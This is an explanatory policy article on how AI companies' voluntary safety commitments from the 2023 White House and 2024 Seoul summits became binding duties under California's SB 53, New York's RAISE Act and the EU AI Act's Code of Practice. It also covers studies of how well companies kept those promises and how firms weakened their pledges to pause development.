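# How voluntary AI company commitments become public law through co-regulation

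## What co-regulation is and which AI rules it describes

In co-regulation, a public authority sets the aims of a body of rules and enforces the rules, while private parties supply some or all of the detail. Versions of it cover meat plants, coal mines and social media platforms. Analysts now also apply the term to the rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because those rules rely on documents that the AI companies write. In 2023 and 2024, the companies first promised governments that they would test their models and publish limits on the risks they would accept. The European Union and several US states have since turned parts of those promises into legal duties. Some critics say that legislatures have instead delegated the power to make binding rules to the companies they are supposed to regulate.

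A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The California law known as SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Only a handful of companies have the computing power, expertise and money to keep working at that level, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Largely the same companies advise and lobby governments everywhere: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI also belongs on the list. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, counts xAI among five developers that have published and updated fuller safety frameworks. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found only three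 models above the 10^26 threshold in May 2026. That is probably an undercount, because outsiders can estimate the computing used to train a model only when they have some information about it.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's own document on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework" and other bills call it a safety and security protocol, but the contents are similar. The company names the severe harms it is guarding against, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack carried out with little human control, and tests its models for abilities that could lead to those harms. It sorts the results into tiers and attaches safeguards to each tier. For example, a model that reaches a given tier might get stronger protection against theft of its weights (the numerical parameters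 that make up the trained model). The company revises the document from time to time and publishes it, often with parts blacked out.

The frameworks depend mainly on their tiers, so the tiers need clear definitions. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI classified its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's own framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. It lists the case as one of evading the rules. Whether or not that charge is fair, outsiders could make it only because the framework tied a specific tier to a specific safeguard. Many frameworks are vaguer. The Future of Life Institute complains of "weak teeth" because some frameworks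 lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. When a threshold has no number, the company decides for itself whether it has crossed it.

### From promises to statutes

The instruments came in this order:

- **July 2023:** leading AI companies give the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the source of the computing threshold in most later state bills.
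- **May 2024:** AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **June 2024:** the EU enacts the AI Act, with duties for providers of general-purpose AI models.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, a stricter bill with a shutdown requirement, and commissions an expert report.
- **June 2025:** Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, deliver that report, with an emphasis on transparency.
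- **July 2025:** the EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may follow to show compliance with the AI Act.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act; President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **By June 2026:** Illinois approves SB 315, which makes outside evaluation compulsory.
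- **June 2026:** a federal executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release.
- **November 2026:** developers must start to register under the RAISE Act.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (WXXI News, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, October 2026; Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026).

CSIS finds that, in most of this sequence, the most demanding state proposals failed and the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. It attributes the resemblance between American and European rules more to the people involved than to one government copying another. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, helped write the California report and was also vice chair of the European Code's working group on transparency. The industry took part just as directly, as when Anthropic published a model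 framework for legislators to use in 2025. This involvement explains why people keep asking who wrote the rules, but it doesn't settle whether the companies captured the process. Expertise on frontier AI is concentrated in a few places, so any competent legislature would have consulted the same people.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and the EU's definition

In its plain sense, "self-regulation" means that firms write, apply and enforce their own rules. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of law, uses the term more broadly, to cover everything from private arrangements with no legal rules behind them to delegated rules that the state enforces. Two people can therefore agree that an industry regulates itself but disagree about whether anyone could be fined for breaking the rules.

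The EU tried to define co-regulation and self-regulation in the *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (2003), a pact among the European Parliament, Council and Commission, the three bodies that make EU law. These were the first definitions the three had agreed on, according to *Better lawmaking Information Note 2*. The pact defines co-regulation as a mechanism by which a legislative act "entrusts the attainment of the objectives defined by the legislative authority" to parties recognised in the field, such as companies, unions, associations or non-governmental organisations. The legislature first sets the objectives in a law, and private parties then work out how to reach them. In self-regulation, companies or associations adopt common guidelines for themselves without such a law, and the EU institutions generally take no position on them.

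The pact sets conditions on co-regulation. The Commission must check that a draft agreement among the parties complies with EU law, including the act that called for it, and must send the draft to the legislature. The act may give Parliament and the Council two months to suggest amendments or object. It must also provide for what happens if a party does not comply or the agreement fails, though the pact's examples are mild, such as regular reports or a clause for revising the law. The European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003) records that Parliament's committee wanted it to refuse any co-regulation law without explicit verification and a call-back mechanism, which lets the legislature take a matter back.

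In 2003 the three institutions agreed not to use co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices are at stake, yet the European Code for general-purpose AI covers risks to fundamental rights. That does not make the Code unlawful, because the institutions concluded a new agreement in April 2016, according to the European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2016). The Council of the EU's *Better law-making agreement* describes it as a replacement for the 2003 text. The old wording still helps to define co-regulation and shows what worried legislators about it, but the AI Act did not have to meet its conditions.

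Officials in continental Europe had long regarded industry codes as a poor substitute for law, but by then European practice had begun to change. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, traces this change through a 2016 code on hate speech, a 2018 code on disinformation that critics faulted for having no enforcement, a stronger version of that code in 2022, and then the Digital Services Act, which made such codes part of the law on online platforms. The article presents the AI Code as the latest step in this development.

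### Enforced self-regulation

The academic idea closest to the AI laws is older than all of this. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed what they called enforced self-regulation. (They use "coregulation" in a narrower sense than the EU, for an industry association that regulates its members under some government oversight. Their example is an Australian code for supermarket scanners, under which a customer whom the till charges the wrong price gets the item free.)

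Under enforced self-regulation, the government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own operations. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and public interest groups may comment at this stage. The company then sets up an independent compliance group to do most of the inspecting. If management overrules that group, the compliance director must report it to the agency and is criminally liable for failing to do so. Government inspectors mainly audit the compliance group but can still investigate for themselves. Breaking the company's rules is an offence, as if the legislature had written them. "Enforced" therefore means both that the state makes the firm regulate itself and that it can punish the firm for breaking its own rules.

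Company accounting illustrates the case for this approach. A law that requires only "true and fair" accounts is hard to enforce, because a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to call its methods acceptable. A single detailed code for all businesses, from corner shops to banks, would fit most of them badly. Under the proposal, each company would write its own specific accounting rules and an agency would ratify them, after which any departure would be plainly unlawful. Ayres and Braithwaite also expect that rules for one firm could change quickly, without setting a precedent for others, and that insiders would know where to look for problems. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite studied, the parent company sent three inspectors, unannounced, twice a year for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect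 the visit.

Two of the objections Ayres and Braithwaite consider matter a great deal for AI. The first is that a company's lawyers will spend longer on its rules than any official will, and will slip in provisions whose effect the agency misses. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they have no satisfactory answer to this. They reply that firms also evade complicated general laws, and that simple rules for one firm may be no easier to evade, but they leave the question to evidence. The second objection is that private bargaining over one company's rules draws less public attention than a national standard, which makes it easier for business to co-opt the regulator. They have a good answer to this one. They would let a mine write its own plan for holding up the roof, but they would make the maximum level of coal dust national and non-negotiable, and close any mine that cannot meet it.

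The work of reviewing each company's plan is a lesser worry. American mine regulators were slow when they began approving companies' plans, but the work became routine, and for about 90 percent of dust-control plans, companies eventually just filled in a questionnaire supplied by the agency. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI regulator could read every framework carefully. It would be harder to find the staff it needs to tell a good framework from a bad one.

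### Management-based regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite's model requires public approval of the company's rules, but much real regulation of this type does not. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a wider category, in which the law requires a firm to write a plan for controlling a risk but lets it choose the measures. The law does specify elements of the plan, such as an analysis of hazards, steps to reduce them and procedures for monitoring. They classify regulation by the stage of the firm's work at which it applies. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or procedures, performance-based rules set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and management-based rules apply earlier, at the planning stage. Government becomes a "meta-regulator", a term Coglianese and Nash use in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*. It directs firms to regulate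 themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do it well enough.

The case for making firms plan is strongest when the government can neither cheaply measure the harm they produce nor identify the right technology for them to use. If it can measure the harm cheaply, it should set a limit and let each firm find the best way to meet it. If the firms in a sector are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the right technology.

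Frontier AI seems to fit that case. The companies resemble one another, but their technology changes month by month, and Coglianese and Lazer consider change over time as important as variety between firms. No one can set a sensible limit by counting AI catastrophes. A regulator can test models for dangerous abilities as a proxy, but how well the tests predict real-world harm is disputed.

Even a tool that fits the problem may not work. Coglianese and Lazer ask what the firm would do if left alone. A firm that would profit from carrying out a good plan may need only a push to start planning. Another firm may study its risks thoroughly for its own reasons but decline to pay for the remedy, so the regulator has to watch what it does with its findings. In the hardest case, the firm's own interests lead it neither to plan well nor to act on a plan. The regulator must then be able to judge both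 the plan and its execution, because otherwise the firm may write a good plan and ignore it, or write a cheap one and follow it faithfully. An AI developer is probably one of the hard cases. It has good reasons of its own to avoid a disaster, but it would not suffer all the harm from one, and it loses money whenever a safeguard delays a release.

Legislators also have to decide how much to prescribe. Massachusetts asks users of toxic chemicals to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The federal Environmental Protection Agency lists eight matters that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. Vague requirements are hard for inspectors to enforce, but detailed ones reduce the flexibility that made the approach attractive.

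### Five questions and two simple cases

Delegation here means a legislature's transfer of power to make binding rules to another body, public or private. Ayres and Braithwaite separate writing rules from monitoring and punishment, and a state can hand over one of these while keeping the rest. So it helps to ask of any regime who writes the rules, who approves them, who can change them, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

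In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to have hazard plans. Coglianese and Lazer describe the system as it stood in 2003. A plant charts each stage of production, identifies what could contaminate the food, and picks out the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. On a line that makes cooked chicken, the oven might be one of these points. For each point, the plant sets a limit (such as a minimum core temperature), decides how often to take measurements, states what it will do if a reading is off, and keeps records. Federal rules prescribe these steps but leave the limits and methods to the plant.

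Suppose the members of a bakers' association agree on a code for labelling allergens, and no law mentions the code. This is self-regulation in the EU's 2003 sense.

| | Meat plant's hazard plan (US, 2003) | Bakers' unenforced code |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content? | The plant, following steps in federal rules | The members, through their association |
| Who approves it? | Nobody in advance; officials can find it inadequate later | The association |
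| Who can change it? | The plant can revise the plan; the department can revise the federal rules | The association, whenever it likes |
| Who checks compliance? | Federal inspectors, from records, samples and observation | Nobody outside the association |
| What happens on a breach? | Failure to meet the federal requirements violates federal regulation | No legal penalty |

Private parties wrote the content in both cases, but the two regimes are very different. The bakers' code binds no one and no lawmaker took part in it, so no legislature delegated anything to them. The meat plant is harder to classify. Its chosen temperature has legal consequences, so in a narrow sense the plant has made a rule, but the rule covers only the plant itself and has to meet criteria that the department wrote. The department also added its own tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* as a public standard alongside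 the plant's private plan, although a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the *Salmonella* standards exceeded the department's legal authority.

A law can require a company to write a plan without making that plan binding. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but the law does not oblige the firm to carry it out. Lawmakers can also delegate rulemaking without involving a private author. In 1990 Congress told the Department of Labor to write safety rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals, which was an ordinary transfer of rulemaking power to a public agency. Whether a company wrote the text therefore matters less than whether the text binds, and whether any public body can refuse it or demand a better one.

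The kind of decision left to the firm also matters. A coal mine drafts its own roof plan, but the state sets the dust limit. A frontier AI framework usually covers both the safeguards and the level of risk at which they apply, and the company makes most of these decisions.

An answer to the five questions can also be correct on paper but not in practice. For example, the people listed under "who checks" may be unable to check. Federal inspectors were present in every meat plant under the department's jurisdiction, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, which found that the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate a hazard plan or judge microbial contamination.

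### Which AI rules count, and what is in dispute

On a first pass, the AI instruments fall along the same range. The White House and Seoul commitments are self-regulation witnessed by a government. The companies chose how to keep their word and faced no legal penalty for breaking it. The European Code comes nearest to the 2003 definition, since a statute sets the objectives, the Code fills in the detail and the Commission enforces the underlying duties. CSIS also calls it coregulatory. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it or face a civil penalty, but no agency approves the framework first, so it is management-based regulation. It has the legal sanction in Ayres and Braithwaite's model, but it gives no official the power to send the developer's rules back.

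In the broad sense of the term, then, both the European Code and SB 53 are co-regulation. Meeting that definition does not show that the arrangement is sensible, and a law can be co-regulation while also delegating power to private parties. American constitutional law limits such delegation, but a regime might respect those limits and still leave the public with a standard that the regulated firms in effect chose.

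Observers disagree about which description better fits what these laws do in practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that outsiders can evaluate and enforce. The Midas Project objects that the companies are writing the standards others use to grade them.

These AI rules are a sensible form of co-regulation. Elected legislatures have decided that severe AI risks need managing, required companies to make their promises public, and made breaking those promises punishable. They have left to the companies only the technical details that no statute could get right or keep current.

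The law punishes a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company decide how demanding that framework is. This leaves the standard to the firms that gain most from a weak one.

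## The White House and Seoul promises and how far companies kept them

The safety frameworks that SB 53 now requires companies to follow began as promises with no penalty for breaking them. Companies made these promises at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Their conduct since then is probably the best evidence of how demanding a standard they set, and how well they keep to it, when nobody can fine them.

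### The eight White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The names come from the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. In the text itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to:

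1. test new models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outside experts (a practice known as red-teaming);
2. work toward sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools, so that people can tell when AI made a recording or an image;
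6. publish reports on what significant new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the eight White House commitments are much firmer than others. Under the first, testers must pay significant attention to whether a model makes weapons easier to build, helps with hacking, controls physical systems or makes copies of itself. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to aims like protecting children, and it is hard to say what would break that promise. None of the eight requires a company to hold a model back. The White House's introduction mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but the commitments go no further than testing, security and reporting. A company could find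 through testing that a model is dangerous, report the danger and release the model anyway without breaking any of the commitments.

Some of the commitments call for outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that they leave open who will audit the companies or hold them to account.

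Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So the companies did not promise to test the models people were already using. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the limit soon stopped excluding the leading developers' new models, which surpassed GPT-4. If it means the day of each release, a company could avoid these commitments by releasing a model slightly weaker than its rival's best. The examples favour the first reading, but the wording allows both.

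Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability also joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Several of these companies do little model development of their own, so the July limit would have required almost nothing of them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore covered any model more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

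That widened the scope for companies behind the frontier, but the September text has qualifiers that the July one lacks. Testers need to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. Companies test and share information only in ways consistent with privacy law, regulation and "contractual obligations". The exception for contracts could be large, since companies negotiate their own. Apple's signing in July 2024, reported in Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, brought the total to sixteen companies. Musk's xAI is not among them.

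### Why the commitments pointed toward law

Both versions say the companies intend to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Only a government can meet that condition, so a company that signed accepted, at least on paper, that legislation on these subjects would follow. The clause also gave legislators a list of subjects, such as testing, security and reporting, on which the industry had already conceded that something was needed. A company could still object to a particular bill, but it would have trouble arguing that the law should not cover testing for dangerous abilities.

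The Biden White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September it described them as an important bridge to government action. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the first step was valuable but "must lead towards future binding regulations".

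The clause is weakly drafted, though. The companies only "intend" to keep the promises for that long. The clause also gives no date, and Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* warned that American legislation might be a long time coming. It doesn't specify whose regulations count, either. A company might argue today that the EU's AI Act or SB 53 has already ended some of its commitments, and no official has the job of telling the company whether it is right.

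### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on what they had published by December 31, 2024. Rishi Bommasani, one of its four authors, also worked on the California report and the European Code.

The White House had supplied no test of whether a company had kept a commitment, so the researchers made one. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text, such as "protect children" or "insider threat detection program." A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the four researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and all four then settled the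 disagreements. The two scorers agreed 76 percent of the time, which is not very high given that random guessing on yes-or-no questions would produce agreement about half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, took the top six places.

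The averages below are from the study. The last column is an inference from the text of the commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Could a company keep it without publishing anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Hardly, since people need a way to recognise the content |
| Public reporting | 64% | No |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Yes |
| Information sharing | 53% | Yes, by sharing in private |
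| Red-teaming | 35% | Only partly, since companies also promised to disclose their procedures |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Yes |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | No, since outsiders need to know about the reward |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Yes |

Watermarking had the highest average score, but that score is inflated. Many companies got full marks because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent, which would still be the highest average of any commitment.

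Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, whichever of the paper's two scores for Palantir is used. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17 percent, but their table of results gives it 100 percent, which raises the average to 23 percent.

### What a low score means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have acted without disclosing it. The second explanation is quite plausible for model weight security, because describing defences in detail helps attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published something, so the others could probably reveal more than they do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments,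 through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, but other companies may have briefed officials in private.

A promise may also not have applied to the company. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, whether or not it was more powerful than the 2023 frontier. The July text did not require a company to produce a safety report on a flagship model weaker than GPT-4.

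These excuses are weak for commitments that involve publication. Outsiders can't respond to a reward they haven't heard of, yet eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on rewards for reporting weaknesses. The problem is clearer in public reporting, where all sixteen companies described their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Companies had committed to include these evaluations in their reports, so secrecy can't explain much of that gap.

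High scores also need caution, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, which the researchers had already counted under public reporting.

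The study cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The leading companies might have tested their models and paid for bug reports anyway, and the higher scores of early signatories would be equally consistent with that. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies would not otherwise have done. The study's firmest conclusion is that, after more than a year, the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and that the confirmed actions tended to be cheap or good for business.

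### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and xAI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on February 7, 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a legal news service, named the four added companies as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brought the total to twenty.

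The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, repeats all eight White House commitments in slightly different words as "current best practices". It has no clause ending the commitments when regulation takes effect. It adds a promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and it lists three outcomes that the framework should serve.

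The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. It has five numbered paragraphs:

- **I:** assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- **II:** set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is to them.
- **III:** explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
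- **IV:** set out what the company will do if a model reaches or passes a threshold.
- **V:** keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph (VI), on assigning roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company. The third is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies agree to publish information on how they are carrying out the commitments, except details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all".

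Paragraphs II and IV contain the main commitments. In paragraph II, the companies promise to set thresholds at which they would treat a severe risk as "intolerable" unless safeguards had reduced it enough. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. Paragraph IV adds a promise that the White House text lacked. In the extreme, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if no safeguards can bring its risks under the thresholds.

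This promise is strong on paper, since it covers development as well as release and makes no exception for cost or competition, but the company itself decides where the threshold lies, how dangerous the model is, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Home governments may have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", but they have no veto. Another provision, near the start of the text, became important in 2026. It allows a company's approach to any of the eight paragraphs to "evolve in the future" if the company announces the change and gives its reasons.

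### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of the signatories' frameworks. An undated edition of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from around the time of the Paris summit, includes eleven, though xAI's was only a draft. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve, adding Nvidia's. So about eleven of the twenty signatories met the deadline or came close to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were well ahead of it, and Anthropic had published its first policy in September 2023, months before the Seoul summit.

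Progress then stopped for a while. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison still has twelve. A later edition of METR's list, also undated but with Nvidia added, shows six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or the framework Samsung had published for AI that runs on its devices.

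The Seoul promise to publish a framework had a deadline and no exemption for companies that had fallen behind. Some of the companies without a framework may have thought they had nothing to manage, because the Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers. Zhipu, now trading as Z.ai, still had no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute also urges Mistral to publish a full one.

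### What reviewers found in the frameworks

METR's comparison mainly describes what the published frameworks have in common, and METR states that listing a policy is no endorsement.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 assessment, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so the difference between a C+ and a B- doesn't mean much. The institute's specific complaints are more useful than the grades, because anyone can compare them with what the companies promised at Seoul.

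The reviewers want measurable thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. An unmeasured threshold is hard to reconcile with the Seoul requirement that people be able to tell when a model has crossed it. On accountability, the reviewers could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group.

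The gap is widest at xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a table from the institute's previous edition, lists xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's own survey response. The 2026 reviewers found that xAI has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, although Paragraph IV asks for one. The company may have changed its practice between the two editions, but it is at least as likely that self-reports are unreliable.

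The best frameworks have improved, though. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta added detail on how it identifies risks. The institute notes that these updates came as European and American compliance deadlines approached. The timing is some evidence, though weak, that legal duties led companies to write more than the Seoul commitments had.

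### The retreat from pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks, and for its first years it included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), Anthropic describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite built on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), and the newsletter Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

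The reason for the change is competition, which is a serious concern. Suppose a careful developer stops because it cannot make its next model safe, while three rivals carry on. A less careful rival releases a dangerous model a few months later anyway, and the careful developer has lost its influence over how the industry handles it. On this view, a promise to stop even if rivals continue badly hurts the company and does very little to protect the public.

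But any company can use the same argument. When several developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause. The new pledge would then apply mainly when one company is far ahead, which is also when it loses least by stopping. The old pledge was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the board, and the institute asks Anthropic to reverse the change. In a comment published with the results, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning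 to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His accusation goes further than the finding, which concerns what the companies have stopped promising. The reviewers nevertheless gave Anthropic the highest marks of any company and praised its commitments to third-party audits.

The change fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, because paragraph IV has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets a company's approach evolve if the company publicly explains why, and that paragraph IV is one of the eight paragraphs open to such changes. On that reading, a company could drop the strongest promise in the document by publishing its reason. Anthropic does revise its policy routinely. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, four of them later than 3.0.

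In the months before the 2026 index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these offers take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. No company has offered to stop first, and none has defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

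If the companies are sincere about their concerns over competition, those concerns are a good argument for regulation. A legal duty to stop that binds every developer removes the fear of losing ground to a rival, at least where the law applies, and no company can provide that assurance alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a durable alternative. SB 53 was already in force by then, but it mainly requires a company to follow its own published framework. A company can therefore legally continue when it lacks a clear lead if its framework allows it.

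## How the European Code of Practice became a route to legal compliance

The EU's AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, including those that made no voluntary commitments to governments. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, describes a method, much of which comes from frameworks companies had already written. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine those that don't comply.

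### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4, Gemini or Llama, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The Act covers providers inside and outside the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, so an American developer that wants European customers has to comply.

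Article 53 sets out the basic duties of providers. They must document their models and give the information to regulators and to the firms that build on them. They must also have a copyright policy. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless their models pose a systemic risk.

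In the Act, systemic risk means harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread widely as other firms build on a model. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief for the European think tank interface, reports that about 33 models were above the Act's threshold in July 2025. The brief contrasts this with the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters expected to cover. But one provider can have several models, so the mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. The Commission can also change the threshold.

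Article 55 gives the providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much remaining risk is acceptable. The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply (Verfassungsblog, *The GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

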